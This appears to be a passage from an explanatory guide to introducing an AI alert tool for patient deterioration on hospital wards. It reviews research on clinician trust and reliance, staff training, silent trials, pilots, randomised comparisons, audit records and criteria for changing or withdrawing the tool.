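These figures are less precise than they look. Participants rated their expectations and intentions in the same questionnaire, so someone generally enthusiastic about AI would tend to score high on both. The statements about "effort" concerned the cost of infrastructure, training and support, so they are weak evidence of whether a nurse would find a screen hard to use. One table also contradicts the main results by linking higher costs with a stronger intention (0.635) and more control with a weaker one (−0.430). Mislabelled rows could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

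Marinescu and colleagues claim that their model "reliably anticipates adoption behaviors", but they did not observe anyone using a system. Other research suggests caution. *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?* (Turner et al., 2010) reviewed studies that measured use as well as opinions. Intention was generally associated with use, but perceived usefulness and ease of use predicted it less reliably. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined experiments on many kinds of behaviour and found that a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A hospital that persuades staff to welcome the ward tool should therefore expect a smaller change in how they use it.

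### What trust surveys measure

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at an American health system, most from intensive care and emergency departments. Seventy-nine per cent of the clinicians agreed that understanding AI outputs increases their trust, while 47 per cent agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues infer from this gap that trust depends on transparency.

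The survey cannot establish that better understanding increases trust, because nobody's understanding changed during it. The 79 per cent who linked the two were agreeing with a general statement about themselves. The 47 per cent figure doesn't mean that the other 53 per cent thought AI unreliable, since the median answer was neutral. An equal share, 79 per cent, agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, so many of these clinicians evidently wanted to trust AI but worried about trusting it too much.

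Trust also depended on the patient. Three-quarters of the clinicians trusted AI for a stable ward patient, but only 47 per cent did for a deteriorating one and 44 per cent for a patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues suggest introducing AI for lower-risk patients first. However, five prescribers they took through a case of septic shock were sceptical about AI for routine early steps and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to support blood pressure. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but asking whether clinicians trust AI in general may be too broad a question to guide a hospital's choice of where to begin.

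Many health professionals who distrust AI still use it. *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026), a press release from Healio, reports a survey of 618 American health professionals, 70 per cent of whom used AI in their practice. Trust in AI was low or very low among 34 per cent of respondents, and 44 per cent of that group still used it at least occasionally. Healio offers its own AI tool for clinicians and benefits if existing tools seem popular but untrustworthy.

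Low trust appears to deter use, based on the release's own figures, although the release describes it as "not a deterrent". If both percentages count the same kind of use, about 83 per cent of the remaining professionals used AI, nearly twice the share among those with low trust. The release also reports that 40 per cent of professionals in organisations that don't support AI used it anyway. Use therefore depends partly on trust and partly on what people need to get done and what they can open on their phones.

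### Routine use without much enthusiasm

CARES-ML, the surgical risk model at Singapore General Hospital, has stayed in use without winning over its users. Ang reported in *Singapore General Hospital assesses patients' surgery risk using predictive AI* that the model was more than 90 per cent accurate in the hospital's tests. Such a figure can raise expectations too high, because if five patients in 100 have a serious complication, software that labels everyone low-risk is 95 per cent accurate despite missing all five.

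In the interviews by Thai and Lum (2026), users complained that the risk results were generic and added little to their judgement, and that the fragmented interface took effort to use. Training was inconsistent, and staff had little evidence that the tool improved patients' outcomes. Together with the unclear roles described earlier, these complaints cover every factor in the 2003 acceptance theory: usefulness, effort, social influence and practical conditions. The hospital had nevertheless used CARES-ML routinely since 2023. Usage figures are a poor measure of staff acceptance when a tool is part of the procedure.

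The interviews took place in 2025, when users already knew the tool. Nobody had recorded what they expected in 2023, so the study can't show whether disappointment caused their complaints. To find out, a hospital should ask users a question such as "How many of ten alerts do you expect to be correct?" before launch and again three months later.

In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, physicians chose greater speed as a benefit of AI more often than greater accuracy or lower cost. A tool that improves decisions but saves no time, like the annotated brain scans discussed earlier, may therefore disappoint them even if it works as designed.

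### Preparing people for an imperfect system

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested whether designers could prepare users for mistakes by software that detected meeting requests in emails. They tried an accuracy indicator, examples of how the software worked, and a slider that controlled how readily it flagged requests. Designs that prepared people for errors increased acceptance of the software. When overall accuracy was the same, people preferred a version that flagged too many emails to one that missed requests.

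The preference may not carry over to hospitals, because a false alert on the ward sends a nurse to a bedside, whereas an unwanted flag in an email takes a moment to ignore. The experiments also measured whether people accepted the software, which is different from whether they could spot its mistakes.

In *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues (2019) asked pathologists what they wanted to know when they were first introduced to an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about its strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do, and how readily it would call something cancer. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to be cautious reads that colleague's reports accordingly, and would need the same kind of information about the software to interpret its results.

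Users' questions about an AI system change as they use it, so a first session can't cover them all. Vijayakumar (2023) found that physicians' expectations of an AI dosing tool differed between stages of exploring it. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians trying a system for the first time often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the reason for its recommendation. Dutch clinicians in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* developed their own working knowledge of AI by experimenting with it, but reported little organisational support when it made errors.

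Later clinical trials have tested only parts of such an introduction. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors still did harm after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. The second trial showed physicians the chatbot's benchmark accuracy, but always alongside a rating of each answer. Showing the benchmark accuracy alone would probably do little, judging by Behzad's income-guessing experiment.

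### When the first alert is wrong

An early mistake can make people reluctant to use a system that performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, before choosing between the model and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

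The timing of a system's errors may matter most to users who can recognise them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) kept an image classifier's overall accuracy constant but showed its errors either early or late. Knowledgeable users who saw the errors early trusted the classifier less for the rest of the session, while those who first saw correct results adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices tended to over-rely on the classifier because they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

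If a hospital starts with the cases the tool handles best, it could encourage over-reliance, as the run of correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's mammogram experiment may have done.

Chance determines which alerts each nurse sees first on the ward. The first alert will be false for about 70 per cent of new users, and the first three will all be false for about a third. Among 100 nurses who have each had ten alerts, about 15 will have seen at most one correct alert, and about another 15 will have seen at least five. These two groups could disagree strongly about the same software. Working through the ten practice alerts from the prototype test, in mixed order, would at least give all nurses the same representative first experience.

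### Why experience may not correct a false belief

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether users correct a bad first impression as they see more patients, in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

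The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled "highly sensitive" | Labelled "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
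| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability once, after the last patient. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither the physicians' ratings nor their general attitudes to AI significantly predicted whom they treated, so Vinas and colleagues left both questions out of the second experiment.

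In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment decisions made the labels look accurate. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover, because more of the first group received a drug that worked. A physician could have discovered this by comparing only treated patients, since about 70 per cent of them recovered under either label.

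That can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians who tested the useless drug saw similar numbers recover in both groups and still favoured the label. Their rating of 67.6 is close to the 70 per cent of treated patients who recovered, so they may have judged the drug by that figure without considering how many patients would have recovered anyway.

The task was also unusually hard for the physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been sensible given so much uncertainty. On a real ward, a nurse can examine the patient and get evidence that these physicians lacked.

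She would still find it hard to judge the tool from memory. She examines patients with alerts more closely, so she is more likely to find something wrong with them. When a patient deteriorates without an alert, she may not see that as the tool's mistake. The hospital should keep count for her, perhaps in a monthly notice giving the number of alerts, how many were correct, and how many patients deteriorated without one.

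### An introduction to the ward tool

The first session could begin with a statement like this: "The tool finds about 40 of every 50 patients who deteriorate and misses the other ten. About three alerts in ten are correct. The tool can't distinguish failing circulation from a painful rib, so examine the patient. If you find a harmless cause, record it and dismiss the alert. Your seniors will support that decision." The statement should promise senior support only if seniors will give it.

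New users could then work through the ten practice alerts and dismiss at least one. *Do as AI say* proposed a similar exercise, with a library of cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses, but called its design an open research question. Someone who knows the ward should run the session. The clinicians Darla and colleagues interviewed favoured hands-on help from trained colleagues, and most rejected static online courses. Twelve of the 22 survey respondents who had used AI at work named insufficient training as a barrier.

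Eight of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, some because they were tired of the term. But if a hospital leaves the term out to gain acceptance, staff can't apply what they know about AI's typical errors. When introducing the system, hospitals should therefore tell staff plainly that it uses AI.

Enthusiasts and sceptics need the same facts, but probably with different emphasis. An attitude questionnaire is a poor way to tell them apart, since attitudes did not predict what the physicians in Vinas's study did. The trainer can instead ask how many of ten alerts each person expects to be correct, then watch how they handle the practice cases. Reminding enthusiasts that the clinician has the final say may add little. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 per cent of students already agreed that a physician's judgement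 should prevail over a well-tested algorithm. Enthusiasts need practice in recognising when to override the system.

Sceptics may need to see what they would lose by ignoring the tool. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the gullet disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 per cent of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it. But sceptics may also have valid objections. Professionals in *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles* feared that patients could be refused surgery because of a high predicted risk of lasting pain. Better accuracy figures would not address that concern, and the trainer should pass it on to the committee responsible for the tool.

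The table shows each part of the introduction and how far it has been tested. Nobody appears to have tested separate versions for enthusiasts and sceptics in clinical work, so the columns for those two groups are suggestions.

| What to cover | For someone who expects too much | For someone who expects too little | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and limits | Ten of the 50 patients who deteriorate trigger no alert | A patient with an alert is about six times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient | Pathologists asked for such information, but its effect on clinical decisions is untested |
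| Typical errors | Begin with a convincing false alert, such as the painful rib | Begin with a correct alert that looked unimportant | Preparing people for errors increased acceptance of email software; the clinical benefit is unknown |
| Ten practice alerts | Count the false alerts they followed | Count the correct alerts they dismissed | Proposed in *Do as AI say*, but not tested there |
| The right to overrule | Practise dismissing an alert after finding a harmless cause | Practise examining the patient before dismissing an alert | Some control made people readier to use a forecasting model; telling clinicians about this right is untested |
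| Whom to tell about an error | A named person and a phone number | The same, with an example of a complaint that led to a change | Untested; clinicians say they lack this support |
| Monthly results for the ward | Draw attention to missed patients and false alerts | Draw attention to correct alerts | Untested; the experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that personal experience is not enough |

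## Testing the settings before and after release

The ward tool now has a settings sheet and an introduction for staff, but both depend on guesses about how people will respond. To test those guesses, the hospital needs to measure the quality of decisions in a way that doesn't just count agreement with the software.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often count how many times people follow correct advice. The count can mislead, because a doctor who already has the right answer doesn't rely on software that merely agrees. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask each person to decide alone, look at the advice and decide again. They then calculate two shares from the cases where either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both:

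relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions that the user corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions that the user kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

A low value for the first share means under-reliance, and a low value for the second means over-reliance.

Suppose clinicians assess 100 invented cases with each of two displays. Without the AI, they are right in 70. The AI is right in 20 of the 30 cases they get wrong, and wrong in 10 of the 70 they get right. The table assumes that clinicians never abandon a right answer that the AI confirms, and never find the right answer when both they and the AI were wrong.

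| First decision | AI's advice | Cases | Right at the end with display A | Right at the end with display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 80 |

With display A, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 60 per cent. With display B, they are 85 and 30 per cent. Compared with display A, display B corrects five more mistakes and causes three more, so it leads to two more correct decisions overall but protects clinicians less against the AI's errors. Display A is the better choice if a mistake that the AI causes does more than 1.67 times as much harm as one it leaves uncorrected.

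Display B's lead also depends on the AI's accuracy. A software update might leave the AI right in only 15 of the 30 cases that clinicians miss and wrong in 15 of the 70 they get right. If clinicians still adopted correct advice and resisted wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would answer 73 cases correctly with display A and about 72 with display B.

Schemmer and colleagues say that reliance on an AI is appropriate only if people do better with it than either they or the AI would do alone. The AI alone is right in 80 of the 100 cases, so neither display meets this standard. The standard is demanding and treats all mistakes as equally serious.

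In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a borderline statistically significant result. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people agree with the AI more, although the data would also fit a small loss of resistance to wrong advice.

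Other experiments have found the trade-off between displays A and B. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were better at following correct advice than people who saw only the contributing features. But they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, so the overall gain did not come from catching more errors.

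The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes these measures as one of three main approaches and notes that research on their validity in different fields is limited. Asking for a first decision may also change the second, and a nurse who receives an alert hasn't had a chance to decide beforehand. In a practice session, the trainer can show her the patient's measurements and ask what she would do before sounding the alert.

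### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Wrong inputs, too many alerts, missed patients, poor calibration | How staff respond |
| Simulation | Broken controls and logs; with real clinicians, responses to wrong advice | Behaviour on a busy ward |
| Small live pilot | Whether staff use the tool, where it gets in the way, obvious safety problems | Modest benefits and rare harms |
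| Randomised comparison | Which display leads to better decisions or care | Effects too small or rare for the number of patients |

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software processes data from current patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes testing a model this way after it had been built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past cases held back for testing, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen case that needed surgery higher than one that didn't. When the team ran it silently on new patients in 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

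The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for the side of the kidney hardly helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran it silently on a second group of patients, where its AUROC was about 0.91. A better explanation could not have fixed errors caused by the file format, so there is little point in comparing displays before silent testing.

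Silent running is also the best time to check calibration and choose a threshold, because the alerts can't yet affect the outcomes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team used results from shadow mode to choose settings for chest X-ray software and prepare its safety documents. For the ward tool, a silent run on 1,000 patients would produce about 135 alerts. If 40 were correct, the tool's actual positive predictive value could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 38 per cent. The range for the share of deteriorating patients that the tool finds would be wider, at 67 to 89 per cent, because only 50 patients deteriorate.

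*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that no formal guidelines exist for silent trials. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is developing them, and its lead would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until guidelines exist, a buyer should ask the vendor what a "silent trial" of its product measured and how long it ran.

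### Simulated clinicians

Simulations can use artificial patients or artificial clinicians. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates the clinicians. Its testbed uses recordings of 276 clinical interviews and an AI that estimates the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress. Programs stand in for psychologists and randomly accept, raise or lower the AI's estimate, or defer the decision, according to set probabilities.

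The researchers simulated 10,000 cases for each of 48 combinations of settings. They varied the display format, the explanations, the time limit, the psychologists' general policy, and whether overriding the AI required an extra confirmation. Requiring the extra confirmation raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

Part of this increase comes from the program's rules. If a simulated psychologist chooses an override whose probability is below a cut-off, the program changes the choice to acceptance. Suppose a simulated psychologist has a 60 per cent chance of accepting the estimate, a 25 per cent chance of raising it and a 15 per cent chance of lowering it. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, the program changes every decision to lower the estimate into an acceptance, so the acceptance rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

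Cenacchi and colleagues call the confirmation a "calibrated guardrail" that improves safety, but higher acceptance is safer only if the AI is right. They also report that 95 per cent of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, and conclude that the confirmation adds almost no time. That is long enough for a program to decide but too short for a psychologist to read the screen.

The testbed is more useful for finding technical faults. It operates the same buttons a clinician would use and records every action, so it can reveal a broken control or a missing log entry before anyone relies on it. The ward team could use a similar program to dismiss thousands of test alerts overnight and check that each reason for dismissal reaches the right person. Cenacchi and colleagues warn against mistaking gains in simulation for clinical benefit, and recommend a small pilot with real clinicians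 next.

### Practice cases with wrong advice

The hospital needs to test how real clinicians respond to errors, using practice patients because the team can't deliberately give wrong advice about real ones. The team should plant errors at this stage, because if all the advice were correct, a display that made clinicians always follow the software would score 100 per cent.

About seven of the ten practice alerts are already false, but the practice cases will probably include no patients whose deterioration the system missed. Only ten of the 865 patients without an alert deteriorate, so 20 picked at random have about a four in five chance of including none of those ten. The team should therefore add a few patients who look unwell but trigger no alert, to see whether nurses still call the doctor.

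A convincing result takes more cases than a team might expect. In the 100-case example, only ten cases test whether clinicians resist wrong advice. If the two displays were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as six out of ten against three out of ten more than a third of the time. The team needs about 40 such cases per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 60 and 30 per cent. Because only one case in ten contains wrong advice, that means about 400 cases per display.

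The team can reduce the total by using a larger share of cases with wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did. But people who see many errors may become more sceptical than they would be on the ward. The team should report the two measures separately, then weight them by the software's usual error rate to estimate the overall effect.

Testing whether a display affects nurses and doctors differently takes about four times as many wrong-advice cases as simply comparing the displays. To detect a 30-percentage-point difference in the effect between the two roles, the team needs about 80 cases per display in each role, or 320 in total, compared with 80 in total for the simple comparison. The cases should also come from many people, because eighty decisions by four nurses would mostly reflect those nurses' habits.

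A hospital with six intensive-care specialists will never reach these numbers alone. It can pool its results with other hospitals or accept that it doesn't know whether specialists need a different display. If it doesn't pool results, it should not describe a display designed for specialists as tested.

### A small live pilot

In a live pilot, the software's output can affect the care of real patients for the first time. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting such studies. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop its 27 items. The guideline treats users as participants alongside patients, because users' experience can affect how well the system works. One item covers learning curves, which show how users' performance changes with practice.

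A comparison group is optional, since small pilots rarely include enough patients and users to show which approach works better. The team may also change the display during the pilot if it does so safely and reports the changes. This suits the ward tool. If nurses can't find the "dismiss" button in the first week, for example, the team can move it then instead of waiting three months.

The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline has no items on interpretability or trust. The experts who developed it left both out because they found no generally accepted way to measure them. A hospital could therefore report every item on the checklist without having tested whether its AI's explanations help. Vasey and colleagues also say that following the guideline doesn't show that a study was well designed.

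*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study that piloted SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

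According to Yesil, doctors' use of the system nevertheless fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the four weeks, and each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 per cent. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60 per cent of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29 per cent after four hours and 10 per cent after eight.

Yesil attributes the fall in use to fatigue, which is plausible within a shift. But later hours can also mean more patients or a different time of day, and nobody randomized these factors. Fatigue also doesn't explain why use fell from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the system was worth opening. They were much more likely to use it when consulting radiologists, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it.

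Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The absence of adverse events offers limited reassurance, because even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the system, it would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 380. Only one output in the sample of 100 was inappropriate, so the pilot could provide little evidence about how doctors handle wrong advice.

It makes sense to run some of the ward tool's practice sessions in the last two hours of a night shift, because nurses who open the second layer at the start of the night may stop doing so by morning.

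### Comparing displays at random

If two displays seem safe in the pilot, the hospital can assign them at random and compare patient outcomes. Randomising by patient would make nurses switch between formats throughout a shift, while randomising by nurse would mean that colleagues discussing the same patient see different displays. Randomising whole wards avoids both problems, but the trial then needs more patients because those on the same ward tend to receive similar care.

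A trial comparing two displays can need thousands of patients. Suppose staff act on 60 per cent of correct alerts with one display and 75 per cent with another. Detecting this difference takes about 150 correct alerts for each display. The ward tool produces 40 correct alerts per 1,000 patients, so the trial needs about 7,500 patients, and more if it randomises by ward. Showing a reduction in deaths would take far more. A single hospital may reasonably decide to randomise only the choices that matter most, such as whether the alert interrupts, and use practice cases to choose the wording.

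Two other guidelines cover this stage. SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI to the final report, which should analyse cases where the AI was wrong, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

### What to record in everyday use

After release, the audit record can supply much of the data the hospital needs to test the settings. Each entry should include the software version, so that the hospital can tell whether a change in behaviour followed an update. The record should also count the alerts that nobody responded to.

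| What to record | What a change could mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Details opened | More interest, or more confusion | Which details, and what the user did afterwards |
| Time from alert to response | A quicker response may come from practice or from skimming | Whether anyone repeated the measurements |
| Overrides, by role and hour of shift | A better model, a worse one, or different habits | A sample of overridden and accepted alerts |
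| Reasons for overrides | A common fault, or the easiest option to click | Whether the same reason leads when its place in the list changes |
| Outcomes, including patients with no alert | Better care, or healthier patients | Whether the ward has begun to admit different patients |

The record should count use of explanations separately from use of evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to say they relied on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on it less. These links were fairly weak and don't show that either habit improved decisions. But a nurse who opens the list of contributing factors may be doing something different from one who opens the original blood results, and a single count of "details viewed" would combine the two.

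### When the override rate falls

A falling override rate could be good or bad, depending on the share of alerts that are correct. The table shows two ways the ward's rate could fall from 67 to 50 per cent. "Less attention" means that staff escalate more alerts without checking the patient.

| | At launch | Better model | Less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| False alerts | 95 | 40 | 95 |
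| Correct alerts overridden | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| False alerts overridden | 86 | 36 | 64 |
| Override rate | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of false alerts overridden | 91% | 90% | 67% |

The two cases differ in the last row. With a better model, staff still override about nine in ten false alerts, but there are fewer of them. With less attention, they override only two-thirds, and needless escalations rise from 9 to 31. The share of false alerts overridden is the closest routine measure to relative self-reliance, which the hospital can't calculate on the ward because nobody records what staff would have decided before seeing the AI's advice.

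Someone has to review a sample of alerts each month and decide which were false. The reviewers should not know whether staff overrode the alert, since that could sway them. They also shouldn't call an alert false just because the patient stayed well after treatment. Reviewers need the notes and measurements from before treatment, but some cases will remain unclear.

Until the review is complete, the hospital can use a quicker check for whether staff are paying less attention. They probably are if they accept more alerts but repeat the patient's measurements less often before escalating. The hospital could also repeat the ten practice alerts, which have known right answers, every six months.

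### When to change or withdraw a setting

Hospitals have little evidence to guide this decision. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found many proposals for who should own a model, report problems and retire it, but few studies of how organisations handle these tasks in practice. The committee should therefore agree on its own triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool.

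The trigger for an investigation has to allow for chance. The ward tool normally misses 10 of every 50 patients who deteriorate, but the number would usually vary between 5 and 16 even if the software didn't change. Investigating whenever it missed 12 would waste time. It would miss 17 or more by chance in only about one or two of every 100 such groups, so 17 is a reasonable trigger. For some faults, a single case should be enough to prompt an investigation.

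The figures below are suggestions for the invented ward.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The tool flags almost everyone or nobody, or shows one patient's data under another's name | Switch it off at once, tell every ward that uses it, and return to routine observations |
| Staff can't override quickly enough and a patient's treatment is late | Remove the block the same day |
| At least 17 of 50 deteriorating patients trigger no alert | Check the inputs and calibration, then reconsider the threshold |
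| Fewer than 20 per cent of alerts are correct across 135 alerts | Look for a change in patients, data or software; stop the interruptions if the cause isn't clear |
| Staff override fewer than 75 per cent of 50 reviewed false alerts | Watch how they handle alerts, then simplify or remove any reason that persuades them without helping them check |
| Responses to correct alerts drop late in the shift | Move essential details to the first layer and reduce the number of interruptions |
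| Hardly anyone opens a layer, and practice cases go equally well without it | Remove the layer |

The senior clinician who can make urgent changes should also be able to switch the tool off at any hour. Staff must be told immediately that it is off, so that nobody takes the absence of alerts to mean that patients are well. Before the alerts return, the corrected version should run on current patients with its output hidden from staff, even if the fault was as small as a file format error.
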